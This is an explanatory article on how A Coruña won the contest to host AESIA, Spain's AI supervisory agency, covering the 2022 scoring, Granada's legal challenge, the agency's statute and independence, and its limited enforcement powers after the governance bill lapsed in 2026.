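# A Coruña as the seat of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency

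## How A Coruña won the agency in 2022

The Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA), Spain's state agency for supervising artificial intelligence, has its seat in A Coruña, a port city in Galicia, in north-west Spain. It comes under the national digital ministry, according to La Voz de Galicia's *La Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial se acerca a Lugo* (2026). Its work in A Coruña includes advising other countries. Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) describes a visit by Polish and Lithuanian civil servants to the agency's building, La Terraza, to learn about applying EU law on AI.

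The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses outright. High-risk systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit scoring, must meet special requirements. Some others, such as chatbots, have transparency obligations, and most have no obligations under the Act. The Act applies directly in every EU country, but the European Commission does not inspect every bank or employer that uses AI, so each country must name its own authorities to do so. In 2022 the Act was still a proposal, under which each country would have one "national supervisory authority". Spain decided to set one up before the law required it.

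A Coruña's city council bid to host AESIA, and the Xunta, the regional government of Galicia, endorsed the bid. The Spanish government, which creates state agencies and decides where they go, chose the winner.

### The contest

On 22 March 2022, the government passed Royal Decree 209/2022, which made the choice of where to locate state bodies a competition. The aim was to move them out of Madrid and spread them across the country. Isabel Rodríguez, then minister for territorial policy, spoke in the Ministerio de Política Territorial's *Isabel Rodríguez* (2022) of bringing institutions closer to citizens and giving people a more equal chance of a public job.

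Under the decree, the Council of Ministers (the Spanish cabinet) opens a contest to host a particular body, which need not exist yet. A Consultative Commission, most of whose members are ministers, publishes the criteria. Regions and local councils then have a month to propose a town, and may also offer a building, money towards setting up the seat, and help for staff who relocate. The ministry concerned assesses the bids, the commission writes an opinion, and the cabinet decides within six months of the start.

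AESIA did not yet exist when the cabinet opened the contest for its seat on 13 September 2022. The budget law for 2022 had authorised the government to promote a law creating it, with €5 million to start it, as esmartcity.es (2022) reported. Two weeks after opening the contest, the cabinet declared it urgent, which halved the deadlines. The call for bids, BOE's *Orden TER/948/2022, de 4 de octubre* (2022) (the BOE is Spain's official gazette), gives the reasons: the budget law called for the agency to be created that same year, the winning city would need time to prepare, the EU would soon require a supervisor, and Spain had promised the European Commission progress under its recovery plan.

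The call specified room for about forty staff, at least 400 square metres, and space for pilot projects. It listed the criteria the commission would consider: social and territorial cohesion, unemployment, depopulation, transport, universities and companies working on AI, and whatever the bidder offered. It did not assign points to these criteria, and their weights became public only with the result.

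Bidding opened on 6 October. A Coruña's council held an urgent plenary session about its bid on 21 October and published the minutes (Ayuntamiento de A Coruña, 2022). Fourteen bids arrived on time: A Coruña, Alicante, Barcelona, Gijón, Granada, Guadalajara, Jerez de la Frontera, Leganés (in the Madrid region), Ourense, Palma, Salamanca, Segovia, Tenerife and Zaragoza. Two more, from Onda and Sant Cugat del Vallès, arrived after midnight on 8 November. Both councils telephoned or wrote first thing that morning to blame technical faults outside their control. The state's digital administration office investigated and could not rule out a fault, and on 14 November the commission unanimously admitted both bids. BOE's *Orden PCM/1203/2022, de 5 de diciembre* (2022), which announced the result, describes the episode and includes the commission's opinion and the ministry's assessment.

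The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation delivered its assessment of the bids on 22 November. It placed A Coruña, Alicante and Granada in its top class, "excellence". On 5 December the commission voted unanimously to recommend A Coruña, and the cabinet approved the choice the same day.

### What the commission credited to A Coruña

The commission's opinion assessed each criterion separately and gave A Coruña the best rating for social and territorial cohesion, for two main reasons. Average net income per person at the end of 2021 was lower in Galicia (€11,453) than in Spain as a whole (€12,269). Galicia also had fewer state bodies than its population would justify, an imbalance the commission wanted to correct, though it gave no count of these bodies. The commission also liked the bid's proposal for a cross-border AI supervision laboratory with northern Portugal.

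The commission gave A Coruña a lower score than other bidders on unemployment because the criterion favoured places with higher rates. The city's rate was 10.9% in the third quarter of 2022, below the national 12.67%. This is the only criterion on which the opinion compares A Coruña with its rivals.

A Coruña was rated "excellent" on depopulation, based on figures for Galicia rather than the city. The government expects more than 30% of Galicia's people to be over 65 by 2035, and only 31% of Galicians live in towns of more than 20,000. Depopulation is a real problem in the Galician countryside, but A Coruña is one of those larger towns. An office of forty people in the region's main economic centre may help Galicia's population, but it is harder to see how it would help inland villages.

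The building was the strongest part of the bid. It measured 1,961 square metres, almost five times the minimum, and the city would hand it over to the state. Transport was also rated "excellent" because of Galicia's three airports, Porto's airport and the high-speed line to Madrid.

The commission had strong local evidence on universities. According to the opinion, the Universidade da Coruña (UDC), the city's public university, was the only general university in Spain to offer three degrees together: computer engineering with all five specialisms, data science, and an AI degree shared with Galicia's other two universities. UDC had carried out 74 AI projects since 2012, and the opinion lists ten of its research groups. But the same entry also counts the institutes and research centres of the University of Santiago de Compostela, which is in another city, although the scoring rules specified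 centres "in the locality".

The entry on publications is weaker still. The bid received an "excellent" for regular publishing on AI, but the evidence was Galicia's 5,957 scientific publications in 2020, across all fields, and its 5.5% share of Spanish patents. Neither figure is specific to AI.

The company figures also mix the two scales, but they give the city's numbers separately. A Coruña had 731 of Galicia's 2,897 information technology firms and 5,507 of the region's 18,984 workers in the sector, and 103 of the local firms worked with AI. Telefónica, KPMG, NTT Data and Indra's subsidiary Minsait had offices in the city. Companies outside the sector had also adopted AI, including the clothing group Inditex and the bank Abanca. According to the opinion's detailed entry, two digital innovation hubs bring together more than 4,200 companies and other bodies, which employ 120,000 people between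 them. The opinion's general summary credits the hubs themselves with generating 10% of Galician employment, but they did not create these jobs.

The bid also promised staff a welcome office and courses in Galician. The council would pay each household up to €2,200 for dental care, €250 for eye care, €1,500 for ear, nose and throat treatment and €4,800 in case of illness. It also offered to cover up to 60% of the interest on a home loan or up to €500 of rent, and to provide up to €500 per child for nursery school and study grants of up to €550. In June 2024, AESIA, the council and the two ministries involved wrote the bid's commitments into an agreement, which the Ayuntamiento de A Coruña (2024) approved.

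The commission conceded two gaps in the bid. The bid made no commitment on the financial costs of setting up the seat, one of the three kinds of offer that the decree names. It also lacked a detailed forecast of the agency's impact. Instead, it listed more than €90 million in investment and funds, over 1,300 jobs, over 150 research projects, 250 students trained, 200 companies involved and 8 patents. The jobs figure is more than thirty times the agency's initial staff of forty. The published text doesn't give a period for these effects or the method used to estimate them.

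### The scores, and the two other finalists

The ministry broke the 21 criteria into 29 items and scored each from 0 to 3. A bid received 0 if it did not mention the point, 1 if it mentioned it without data, 2 if it met the criterion, and 3 if it met it excellently. The maximum score was 87. The ministry divided this scale into five equal bands, from "not valid" to "excellence", which began at 69.6 points, or 80% of the maximum. Any bid without 400 square metres of space was excluded.

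The town's own characteristics, mostly its universities and companies, were worth 48 of the 87 points. The general criteria (cohesion, public services, unemployment and depopulation) were worth 12. The ministry found no way to tell the bidders apart on public services and gave them all full marks, so only 9 points were left for the aims that had inspired the decree. These weights favoured cities that were already strong in technology. That may well be right for an agency that has to recruit engineers, but it does not fit well with the minister's speeches.

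The ministry did not publish the totals. It published its comments on the three finalists, and these allow a rough comparison.

| | A Coruña | Alicante | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,961 m² | 1,090 m² | 1,074 m² |
| Unemployment | 10.9% | 19.37% | 25.7% in the city, 22.55% in the province |
| University AI research | 74 projects since 2012 | 378 publications in ten years, with 3,109 citations | 3,498 publications since 1990, with 87,041 citations |
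| Companies | 103 technology firms working with AI | 148 AI firms in the city | 874 technology firms |
| Costs of the seat | no commitment | regional government pays rent and upkeep for 25 years | up to €1.3 million |
| Jobs promised | over 1,300 | 33,250 by 2035 | about 10,000 in five years |
| Full impact forecast | no | yes | yes |

Granada looks like a much stronger candidate on research. Its university placed 33rd in the world in a 2022 US News ranking of universities for AI, and was the only Spanish one listed. Granada also had a stronger claim on need. It was the provincial capital with the highest unemployment in Spain, and average income in the province was €10,463 according to the file, lower than the Galician figure that had earned A Coruña its top rating for cohesion. Alicante had the best airport, with 172 routes, and was home to a unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI research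 centres. A Coruña had the largest building. It also had the least extravagant job forecast of the three, a merit the ministry's scale had no way to reward.

The ministry's wording also suggests that Granada came first. Where the ministry did not give its highest praise, it tended to write "very positive", a phrase it used for one criterion in Granada's file, three in A Coruña's and six in Alicante's. This count is only a rough guide, because several entries carry no rating. The report also lists the best-rated bids in the order Granada, Alicante, A Coruña. The list is weak evidence by itself, because the ministry did not call it a ranking and the order is reverse alphabetical.

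Some of the marks are hard to defend. Granada was rated "very positive" for equipment after offering €150,000 to furnish forty workplaces and €200,000 to equip pilot projects, while A Coruña was rated "excellence" for offering to analyse what the agency would need and then supply it, without naming a sum. The commission also changed two of the ministry's ratings for A Coruña. It lowered the one for unemployment, which the ministry had rated "optimal" despite giving reasons for the opposite conclusion, and raised the one for commitments from "very positive" to "excellent" while repeating that the commitment on costs was missing.

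The commission's opinion gives reasons for choosing A Coruña but does not explain why it was better than Granada. One reason that would separate the two cities is the shortage of state bodies in Galicia. Another may be that the cabinet gave the new Spanish Space Agency to Seville on the same day. Seville, like Granada, is in Andalusia, and giving one region two agencies would have looked odd in a policy of spreading them out. This second reason is a guess and does not appear in the opinion.

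### Granada goes to court

The government defended the result the same day in *El Gobierno acuerda la sede de la Agencia Espacial Española en Sevilla* (Ministerio de Política Territorial, 2022). It called the process objective and technical, stressed that the commission had been unanimous, and presented the 37 bids from 14 regions across the two contests as a success. It also announced that Spain was now the first EU country with an agency for supervising AI, although at that point it had only chosen the agency's location.

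The government's defenders could point out that the criteria were public from October. But the commission's unanimous vote shows only that the government had a common position. According to the ministry's report, the commission had a chair, a deputy and eight other members, and all except the deputy were ministers. The cabinet adopted their advice within hours. The same vote by an outside panel would have been evidence about the bids.

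Nadia Calviño, the minister for economic affairs, drew particular suspicion among the nine. She headed the ministry that assessed the bids, sat on the commission and jointly proposed the decision to the cabinet, and her family roots are in A Coruña. The association Juntos por Granada maintained that she had "induced" the choice, The Objective reported when the Supreme Court admitted the association's appeal. Her overlapping roles are a fair objection to the procedure but weak evidence of favouritism, since her own ministry's document is the one that makes Granada look best.

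The decision caused lasting anger in Granada. At the university's assembly a week later, a professor about to stand for rector backed the sitting rector's view that the state now owed the city compensation, according to the minutes of the Universidad de Granada. Like Juntos por Granada, the city council (appeal 2/78/2023) and the university (appeal 2/85/2023) went to the Supreme Court. BOE's *Resolución de 16 de marzo de 2023* (2023) shows that these two appeals challenged the order of 5 December itself. The Space Agency contest also went to the Supreme Court. The region of Aragón had challenged its opening and its criteria (BOE, 2023), and Teruel's council challenged the choice of Seville (BOE, 2023).

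Granada's council first asked the judges to suspend the decision while they considered the case. Ahora Granada reports that the judges refused because they saw no risk of an irreversible situation, and that they declined to examine an association's request because they held that the association had no standing. About a year after the cabinet's decision, the newspaper reports, the court found against Granada because it is for the Council of Ministers to make the final choice and give reasons for it. The city's mayor called the judgment unjust. The provincial council and the Andalusian government called the original decision partisan.

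The court's reasoning fits the decree, which lets the commission consider even towns that never bid. That would make no sense if the highest score had to win. The points informed a political decision, and the cabinet could choose the third-best bid as long as it gave reasons. The judgment therefore settles who had the right to choose but leaves open whether Granada had more points, and the official text omits the totals that would answer that. When a complaint about the seat decision came before Spain's transparency authority in 2023, the reply on file consisted at least partly of links to that same text (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023).

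The government still uses this procedure. In June 2026 it chose Córdoba for the new authority that investigates transport accidents and gave the city a year to find a more suitable building, according to the BOE (2026). In July Zaragoza won the State Public Health Agency. Granada had bid for that agency too and came second in the assessment, with low marks for transport links, according to Europa Press' *Granada, segunda ciudad mejor valorada para la Agencia de Salud Pública* (2026). Lugo, which is in Galicia like A Coruña, also lost. Its council blamed the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and called the contest "a political process", according to Siso Zapata's *Lugo pierde ante Zaragoza y se queda sin sede* (2026).

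## Setting up the agency in the city

AESIA did not yet legally exist when the cabinet chose A Coruña as its seat on 5 December 2022, though it already had the offer of a building. Law 28/2022 of 21 December, on start-ups, provided for the agency's creation, and the cabinet approved its statute on 22 August 2023. The BOE published the statute as *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023) on 2 September, and it took effect the next day.

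### What the statute set up

AESIA is a state agency, which in Spanish law means a public body with its own legal personality and assets, and autonomy in its management. Its statute still attaches it to the digital ministry through the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and the secretary of state is automatically the agency's president. The ministry has since changed its name, but AESIA's *Información Institucional* describes the same attachment.

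The president chairs a governing council of nine. The other members are the director, four officials from the digital ministry, one official each from the finance and industry ministries, and an AI expert proposed by two advisory bodies. The digital minister appoints them. The council decides by majority, and the president has a casting vote. The digital ministry has five of the nine votes, counting the president's but not the director's.

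The council must meet at least every six months. It approves the accounts, the list of posts and agreements with other bodies. A control commission made up of council members checks the agency's finances and performance. Its members may not have management duties in the agency.

The director runs the agency day to day and answers to the president. The director must have suitable qualifications and experience, particularly in AI, and may not hold another job while in office. The council appoints and removes the director on the president's proposal. The articles on the post set no term of office and no grounds for dismissal, so a secretary of state who wants a new director needs only a council majority, which the ministry already has.

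Two subdirectorates and a general secretariat work under the director. The subdirectorate for reports and testing infrastructure promotes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems against the rules with the authorities' help. It also assesses the AI systems that public bodies use. The other subdirectorate has four departments. One inspects AI systems and investigates possible offences, while the others follow trends, deal with outside organisations, and run courses and public campaigns. The general secretariat handles staff, money, legal work and the building, and its lawyers review penalty cases before the director decides them.

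### Goals, posts and money

Spanish law also requires a new public body to have an initial action plan. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), revised in August 2024, sets seven goals: set up the governing bodies, carry out the agency's functions, build its organisation and fit out the seat, recruit and manage staff, prepare administrative procedures, install computer systems, and make the agency known. All the work on AI comes under the second goal, while the other six concern getting the office running.

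The indicators for the second goal are mostly counts, such as the number of inspections, penalties, meetings or people trained in a year. They would measure how active the agency was, but would be of little help in judging whether AI systems in Spain had become safer.

The plan provides for 23 people in the first year and 41 from 2024, unless the agency's powers grow. The supervision unit would start with a head, a specialist and a secretary. The director's office would have six people.

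The plan estimates spending of €1.45 million for 2023, including about €598,000 for staff. This was well below the €5 million that year's state budget had set aside for AI supervision. The estimate for 2024 is exactly €5 million, with €2.51 million for staff and €2.49 million for everything else, so the planners seem to have worked backwards from the money available. The largest non-staff item that year is €1.17 million for outside studies and technical work. Another €281,000 is for relocating employees.

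These are forecasts, and the 2023 ones were already out of date when the ministry revised the plan. The revised plan still includes €49,937 for a director's pay in 2023, although the agency had no director that year. It gives a total of 23 initial posts, but its lists for each unit add up to 22.

The plan also describes a somewhat different agency from the one in the statute. It puts the inspectors in their own subdirectorate, adds a national certification centre, gives the director a five-year term and enlarges the council to fourteen by adding officials from five more ministries. It also proposes an AI safety institute. The BOE's consolidated text of the statute shows no amendments, and an action plan cannot override a royal decree. The most likely explanation is that the ministry meant to change the statute and wrote the plan as though it had already done so.

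### From decree to working office

The statute gave the government three months, until early December 2023, to form the council, and the agency would formally start work the day the council was formed. The statute also required the council to appoint a director at its first meeting. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported the council's membership on 13 December, with Carme Artigas, then secretary of state, as president. Appointing a director took another six months.

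The Ministry for Digital Transformation opened the selection for director-general on 8 April 2024 and received 106 applications, according to its announcement *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024). A committee of experts advised the president. On 12 June the council appointed Ignasi Belda, a computer engineer with doctorates in AI applied to the life sciences and in science and technology law. The official notice, BOE's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2024* (2024), gives his name as Ignacio Belda Reig.

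The government presented the agency in A Coruña later that month. The slides, *AESIA*, from La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, list five roles: a "think and do tank" on AI, the tasks in the AI Act, coordination with the EU's institutions, a sandbox for innovation, and a part in the international debate. According to the next steps in the slides, the agency still had to hire specialists and select enough civil servants and other staff to reach a "critical mass".

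The statute places the agency's seat in La Terraza, the building in the Méndez Núñez gardens that A Coruña offered in its bid, and refers to the commitments on premises that the city made then. The city was to hand the building over when the cabinet approved the statute, in August 2023. A year later, according to the action plan, work on designing and adapting the space had only begun. The agency was established there by 2026, when it received delegations from Poland and Lithuania, according to Código Cero. The statute also gives A Coruña some protection against losing the seat, because the government cannot move it without repeating the procedure of Royal Decree 209/2022.

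In December 2025 AESIA (2025) expected to have 55 employees in the following quarter, 14 more than the 41 planned. This too was a forecast, but it suggests that the agency managed to attract people to A Coruña. The planners had worried that it might not. They expected a large share of the first staff to transfer from existing posts elsewhere, and wanted incentives to persuade them to move.

### Two directors in two years

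Belda stayed for about a year and a half. According to BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026), the council agreed on 18 December 2025 to his departure "at his own request", with effect from 6 January 2026. The notice gives no further reason. AESIA says he set up the organisation in A Coruña, took part in about twenty EU working groups and opened a channel that received more than five hundred enquiries from the public about the use of AI.

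At the same meeting the council appointed Alberto Gago Fernández director, by a unanimous vote of those present according to BOE (2026). Gago took over on 7 January. The new director has a background in translation, European law, data protection and international relations, and so is closer to law and policy than the previous director, an engineer. The Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025) presented the appointment as the start of a "new stage".

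An interview published on 22 January, about two weeks after the handover, still called Belda the director. Gago was still in post in September 2026, when Economía Digital published *El director de la Aesia* (2026), an interview in which Gago argued that AI was not out of control but needed more transparency to earn trust.

### Was it the first in the EU?

The government has called AESIA a first since the day it chose the seat, sixteen days before the date of the law that provided for the agency. The wording was vaguer in the June 2024 slides ("pioneer in Europe") and in the ministry's announcement of Gago's appointment ("pioneering institution"). The January interview, MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026), returns to the stronger claim that AESIA is "Europe's first agency for AI monitoring".

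A budget law authorised the agency in December 2021, and its statute followed in September 2023, eleven months before the EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. No other EU country seems to have created a separate body to supervise AI so early. But the agency had no director until seven weeks before the Act entered into force, and it was still short of staff then.

The agency's powers were also limited at first. Until the EU rules came in, its statute only let it offer companies voluntary quality seals and write non-binding reports on their AI systems. It was still preparing to supervise, which the claim to be first leaves out.

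Other countries gave the work to existing regulators. In January 2023, months before AESIA had a statute, a new unit in the Dutch data protection authority began coordinating the oversight of algorithms. Italy passed a law in 2025 that divided the tasks under the AI Act between its digital and cybersecurity agencies. Authorities like these already have offices, inspectors and procedures, while Spain needed about nine months from the statute just to appoint a director. But they also have to divide their money and attention between AI and their older duties. Spain can fairly claim that it was first to set up a dedicated agency, but it would be much harder to defend a claim that it was first to have officials working on the problem.

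### Independence from the ministry

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AESIA's president is a secretary of state and most of its council members come from one ministry, which is an odd structure for an agency that must meet that requirement.

As safeguards, the statute lists "technical independence" among the agency's principles and gives the agency full autonomy in its work. Only civil servants may exercise public powers, and the managers below the director must be career civil servants from the top grade. The inspectors prepare penalty cases and the director decides them. The agency's decisions are final within the administration, so a company that disagrees with one cannot appeal to the minister and has to go to court.

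Other articles of the statute, however, limit the agency's independence. The director must manage the agency in line with guidelines from the ministry, and the president can issue directives on how it carries out its functions. The digital and finance ministries approve, by joint order, a four-year management contract that sets the agency's objectives and maximum staff. The statute also bases technical independence on the training, professionalism and responsibility of the staff, but these qualities don't prevent a superior from giving instructions.

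AESIA's attachment to a ministry is probably compatible with the AI Act as long as nobody interferes in individual cases. Guidelines on management are very different from orders about a particular case, and the Act requires less independence than EU data protection law does. Data protection authorities may not take instructions from anyone, and a government can dismiss their members only in narrow circumstances, such as serious misconduct. Article 70 of the AI Act has no equivalent rules.

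The agency's independence is less convincing where the state itself uses AI. The statute allows the agency to issue binding reports on whether a public body may start or continue using an AI system. Some of those systems may belong to the ministry that appoints the agency's council. To block one of them, the agency would have to rule against the people who can replace its director, and its technical independence gives it little protection from them.

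The action plan would have strengthened the agency's independence in some ways. A five-year term would have made the director harder to remove, and the digital ministry would have had only five of fourteen votes, although government officials would still have held nearly all the others. The plan also drops the word "technical" before "independence". But it would have let the secretary of state's department choose the outside expert, whereas the statute gives two advisory bodies a say.

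Belda asked to leave, so his departure is little evidence of whether the director's post is merely a political appointment. The next change of government will be a better test. A new government would normally appoint its own secretary of state, who would become AESIA's president at once and could propose a new director at the next council meeting. If the existing director stayed, that would be some evidence that the post is more than a political appointment.

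### What has grown around the seat

The clearest addition is the ideas laboratory, which the agency presented in April 2026. The statute had no such unit, only departments for trends and for public awareness. The action plan brought much of their work together in a "laboratory of ideas and action" with three initial posts. Its task is to build social agreement on the limits of AI. It would organise debates, publish reports that public bodies, companies or citizens' groups could request, and give technical advice to judges who asked for it. Belda described it to MAPFRE Global Risks as a body that would represent society as a whole and anticipate the effects of AI.

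The laboratory exists because of the agency, and A Coruña had very little to do with its creation. It was part of the national plan and would presumably have opened in Granada if that city had won the contest. A Coruña gains the laboratory's staff and visitors, and local researchers have easier contact with it.

The University of A Coruña (UDC) was already working on AI and had a research centre for information and communication technologies, CITIC, before AESIA existed. The strength of both helped to attract the agency. The statute lets AESIA sign agreements with universities and other bodies. Projects that begin with such an agreement count as effects of the seat, but not those the UDC could have won with any other partner, even if AESIA's name appears on them.

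Galicia's own AI policy has the weakest link to the agency. Regional institutions produced the Xunta's AI strategy and the 2025 regional AI law, and they can make policy for their own administration wherever the state puts its offices. AESIA's statute limits it to matters the state is responsible for and assumes that the regions will have their own AI authorities, from which the agency's president can request information. Having the agency in A Coruña may plausibly have made AI a more attractive subject for Galician politicians, but any such effect is hard to separate from the general rise in interest in AI since 2022, which regions without an agency have also seen.

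The agency itself can account for only a small part of the more than 1,300 jobs and €90 million in investment and funds that the bid promised. Its expected 55 employees are about 4% of the promised jobs, and some may hold posts that the state moved from elsewhere, which benefits A Coruña but does not add jobs in Spain as a whole. At the planned €5 million a year, the agency would take eighteen years to spend €90 million, and part of that money would go to contractors and travel outside the city.

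The rest would have to come from companies and projects that chose A Coruña because of the agency. The action plan offers no good way to identify them, because its indicators track AESIA's national functions and not the local economy. A count of new AI firms in the city would not show whether the agency attracted them. Many of the firms already working with AI there in 2022 would probably have grown without it. Better evidence would come from comparing A Coruña with similar cities that did not get the agency, starting with the unsuccessful finalists, Granada and Alicante.

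## What the agency can and cannot enforce

In December 2026 AESIA can advise companies, run tests and publish guidance, but it very probably cannot fine anyone under the AI Act. The Act leaves penalties to national law, and the Spanish bill that would have created them lapsed in October. The EU also postponed the rules on high-risk systems in July, so for now the agency has less to enforce than its founders expected.

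### The roles and the maximum fines

The AI Act requires each country to have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems that are on the market or in use. The authority can demand documents and training data, inspect a company's premises, order changes to a system and take it off the market. It can ask for the source code of a high-risk system if other checks have not established whether it complies. One authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for the European Commission, other countries and the public.

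Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside organisations that certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Apart from systems in regulated products, only biometric systems may need this certification. For the other high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, developers assess their own systems.

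The Act caps fines for banned practices at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. For small and medium-sized companies, each cap is the lower of the two figures.

Some of the best-known AI products are outside AESIA's authority. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) also gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects a breach involving one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months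 to say whether it will.

### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Council of the EU gave the Omnibus final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| The eight original bans, such as the one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
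| National authorities, penalties and general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, market surveillance and complaints | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI systems for sexual deepfakes without consent and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation in each country | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
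| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said the delay was mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The second reason applies only partly to Spain, which had an agency early but no law giving it full powers.

The Omnibus also clarified an exemption that may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules will not cover a system that went on the market before they apply, unless its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A company could sell a hiring tool in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements if it sold the first copy before 2 December 2027 and had not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

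### How the governance bill divided the work

The Spanish cabinet approved a first draft of the governance bill on 11 March 2025, and the text reached parliament about fifteen months later. The lower house sent it to its economy committee on 8 June 2026 and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments, according to the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026).

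The government's March draft gave the Central Electoral Board supervision of AI in elections and set minimum fines, including €7.5 million for banned practices. The June text gave that role to AESIA and kept only the maximum fines. The government also reclassified the text as an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in the lower house. Only the provisions on elections and on police use of remote biometric identification required that status.

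The bill spread supervision across existing regulators, on the argument that they know their own sectors.

| Authority | What it would have supervised |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Hiring and management of workers, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services, elections, transparency duties; bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and inferring emotions at work or in education |
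| Data protection authorities | Most biometric identification and categorisation, migration and borders; bans on scraping facial images and on sorting people by sensitive traits through biometrics |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Police and courts; bans on predicting crime from profiling and on most live facial recognition by police in public places |
| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator, CNMV | Credit scoring by firms they supervise |
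| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product regulators | AI in products such as medical devices and toys |

AESIA would also have been responsible for anything the bill did not assign, and would have stepped in for a product regulator that reported that it lacked staff, money or technical means. As the single point of contact, it would have chaired a joint commission of the supervisors, though the commission's decisions would not have bound the judges' council or the independent regulators.

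This division makes sense for specialised fields, but it puts some companies under more than one authority. A bank that used AI both to score borrowers and to screen job applicants would have answered to the Bank of Spain for the first and to AESIA for the second. The bill would have partly addressed this by making AESIA a single window for complaints from anyone, with ten working days to pass each case to the right authority. Complainants would not have become parties to any resulting penalty proceedings.

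The notifying role went to the Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, a department of the digital ministry, with the national accreditation body, ENAC, helping to assess the certifiers. Product sectors would have kept their existing notifying authorities. AESIA would therefore have inspected systems without choosing who certifies them. However, the directorate belongs to the State Secretariat whose head presides over AESIA.

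The bill also addressed the objection that the ministry controls AESIA. It would have required the government to start reforming the agency within six months of the law taking effect, to guarantee freedom from instructions, fixed terms for its managers and limited grounds for dismissing them. It set no deadline for finishing the reform, but AESIA's role in elections would have begun only once the reform took effect.

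### Fines for companies, warnings for public bodies

The bill had three grades of infringement, with two levels of fine in the top grade. The maximum fine for a company, unless it was small or medium-sized, was a fixed amount or a percentage of its turnover, whichever was higher.

| Grade | Main examples | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
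| Very serious | Failing to report a serious incident with a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Selling a high-risk system without the required assessment; using one without proper human oversight; not disclosing a deepfake | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | Missing contact details; incomplete answers to an authority | €500,000 or 0.5% |

The bill set lower maximum fines than the AI Act for breaches of most high-risk duties, although its preamble presents these limits as in line with the Act. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for those breaches. The bill classed nearly all of them as serious, with a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1%. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would have fallen from €60 million to €20 million. An offender could then have halved the fine by admitting responsibility and paying early.

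The case against Spain's lower ceiling seems stronger than the case for it when applied to the largest companies, where the percentage decides the amount. The Act requires dissuasive penalties, and a country arguably should not rule out in advance two-thirds of the fine that EU law allows. Spain could respond that the Act says "up to".

Public bodies would have faced no fines. The supervisor would have declared the infringement, issued a warning and ordered corrections, and officials could have faced separate disciplinary action. The Act lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies. The exemption is defensible because fining a ministry mostly moves public money from one account to another, but it makes the power to order corrections more important. A local council that ignored such an order would have faced little financial risk.

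The bill would also have required state bodies to list the AI systems they use in electronic administrative procedures and to appoint an AI officer. The list would have left out defence and fraud detection, among other areas. Omitting fraud detection was a large gap because mistaken decisions there can be among the most harmful to citizens.

The bill already needed amending when it lapsed, because its article on banned practices listed the original eight and the Omnibus had added two more a month after the bill reached parliament.

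### The election and what may follow

On 5 October 2026, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez called an early general election for 29 November. Unfinished bills lapse when parliament dissolves, and *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto Marco sanitario* (Caballero, 2026) listed AI regulation among the measures that would not pass.

The conservative People's Party (PP), then in opposition, won the election. With almost 90% of the vote counted, it had 133 seats, enough for an absolute majority together with Vox, a party to its right, according to Europa Press' *El PP gana las elecciones y suma mayoría absoluta con Vox* (2026).

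The PP's record suggests that it would keep the agency. Its group in the European Parliament backed the AI Act in 2024, and the Xunta, which the PP runs, endorsed A Coruña's bid. Vox campaigns against EU regulation and for fewer public bodies, so it is less likely to support the agency. These are inferences from the parties' general positions, which don't commit either party on AESIA's powers.

The outgoing government is a caretaker and may not present bills. A new government could send the old text back to parliament, or put most of it into a decree-law, which takes effect at once but needs the lower house's approval within thirty days. The articles that require an organic law would have to wait. Spain used a decree-law in 2018 to introduce penalties under EU data protection law while the full law was still in parliament. The AI Act requires Spain to provide for penalties, whoever governs.

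### What AESIA can do without the law

AESIA's clearest powers are those in its statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), that compel no one, such as training and voluntary certification. They do not depend on the lapsed bill.

AESIA's power to supervise companies is less clear. The statute gives AESIA the inspection and penalty functions that EU law assigns to it, but the AI Act assigns them to "market surveillance authorities" without naming any Spanish body. Spanish law therefore has to designate AESIA as one of these authorities, and the statute can be read either way on whether it does so.

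On a broad reading of its statute, AESIA could already demand documents and carry out inspections, because the AI Act applies directly. The statute makes the agency responsible for supervising AI systems within the state's powers, and the government created it for this role.

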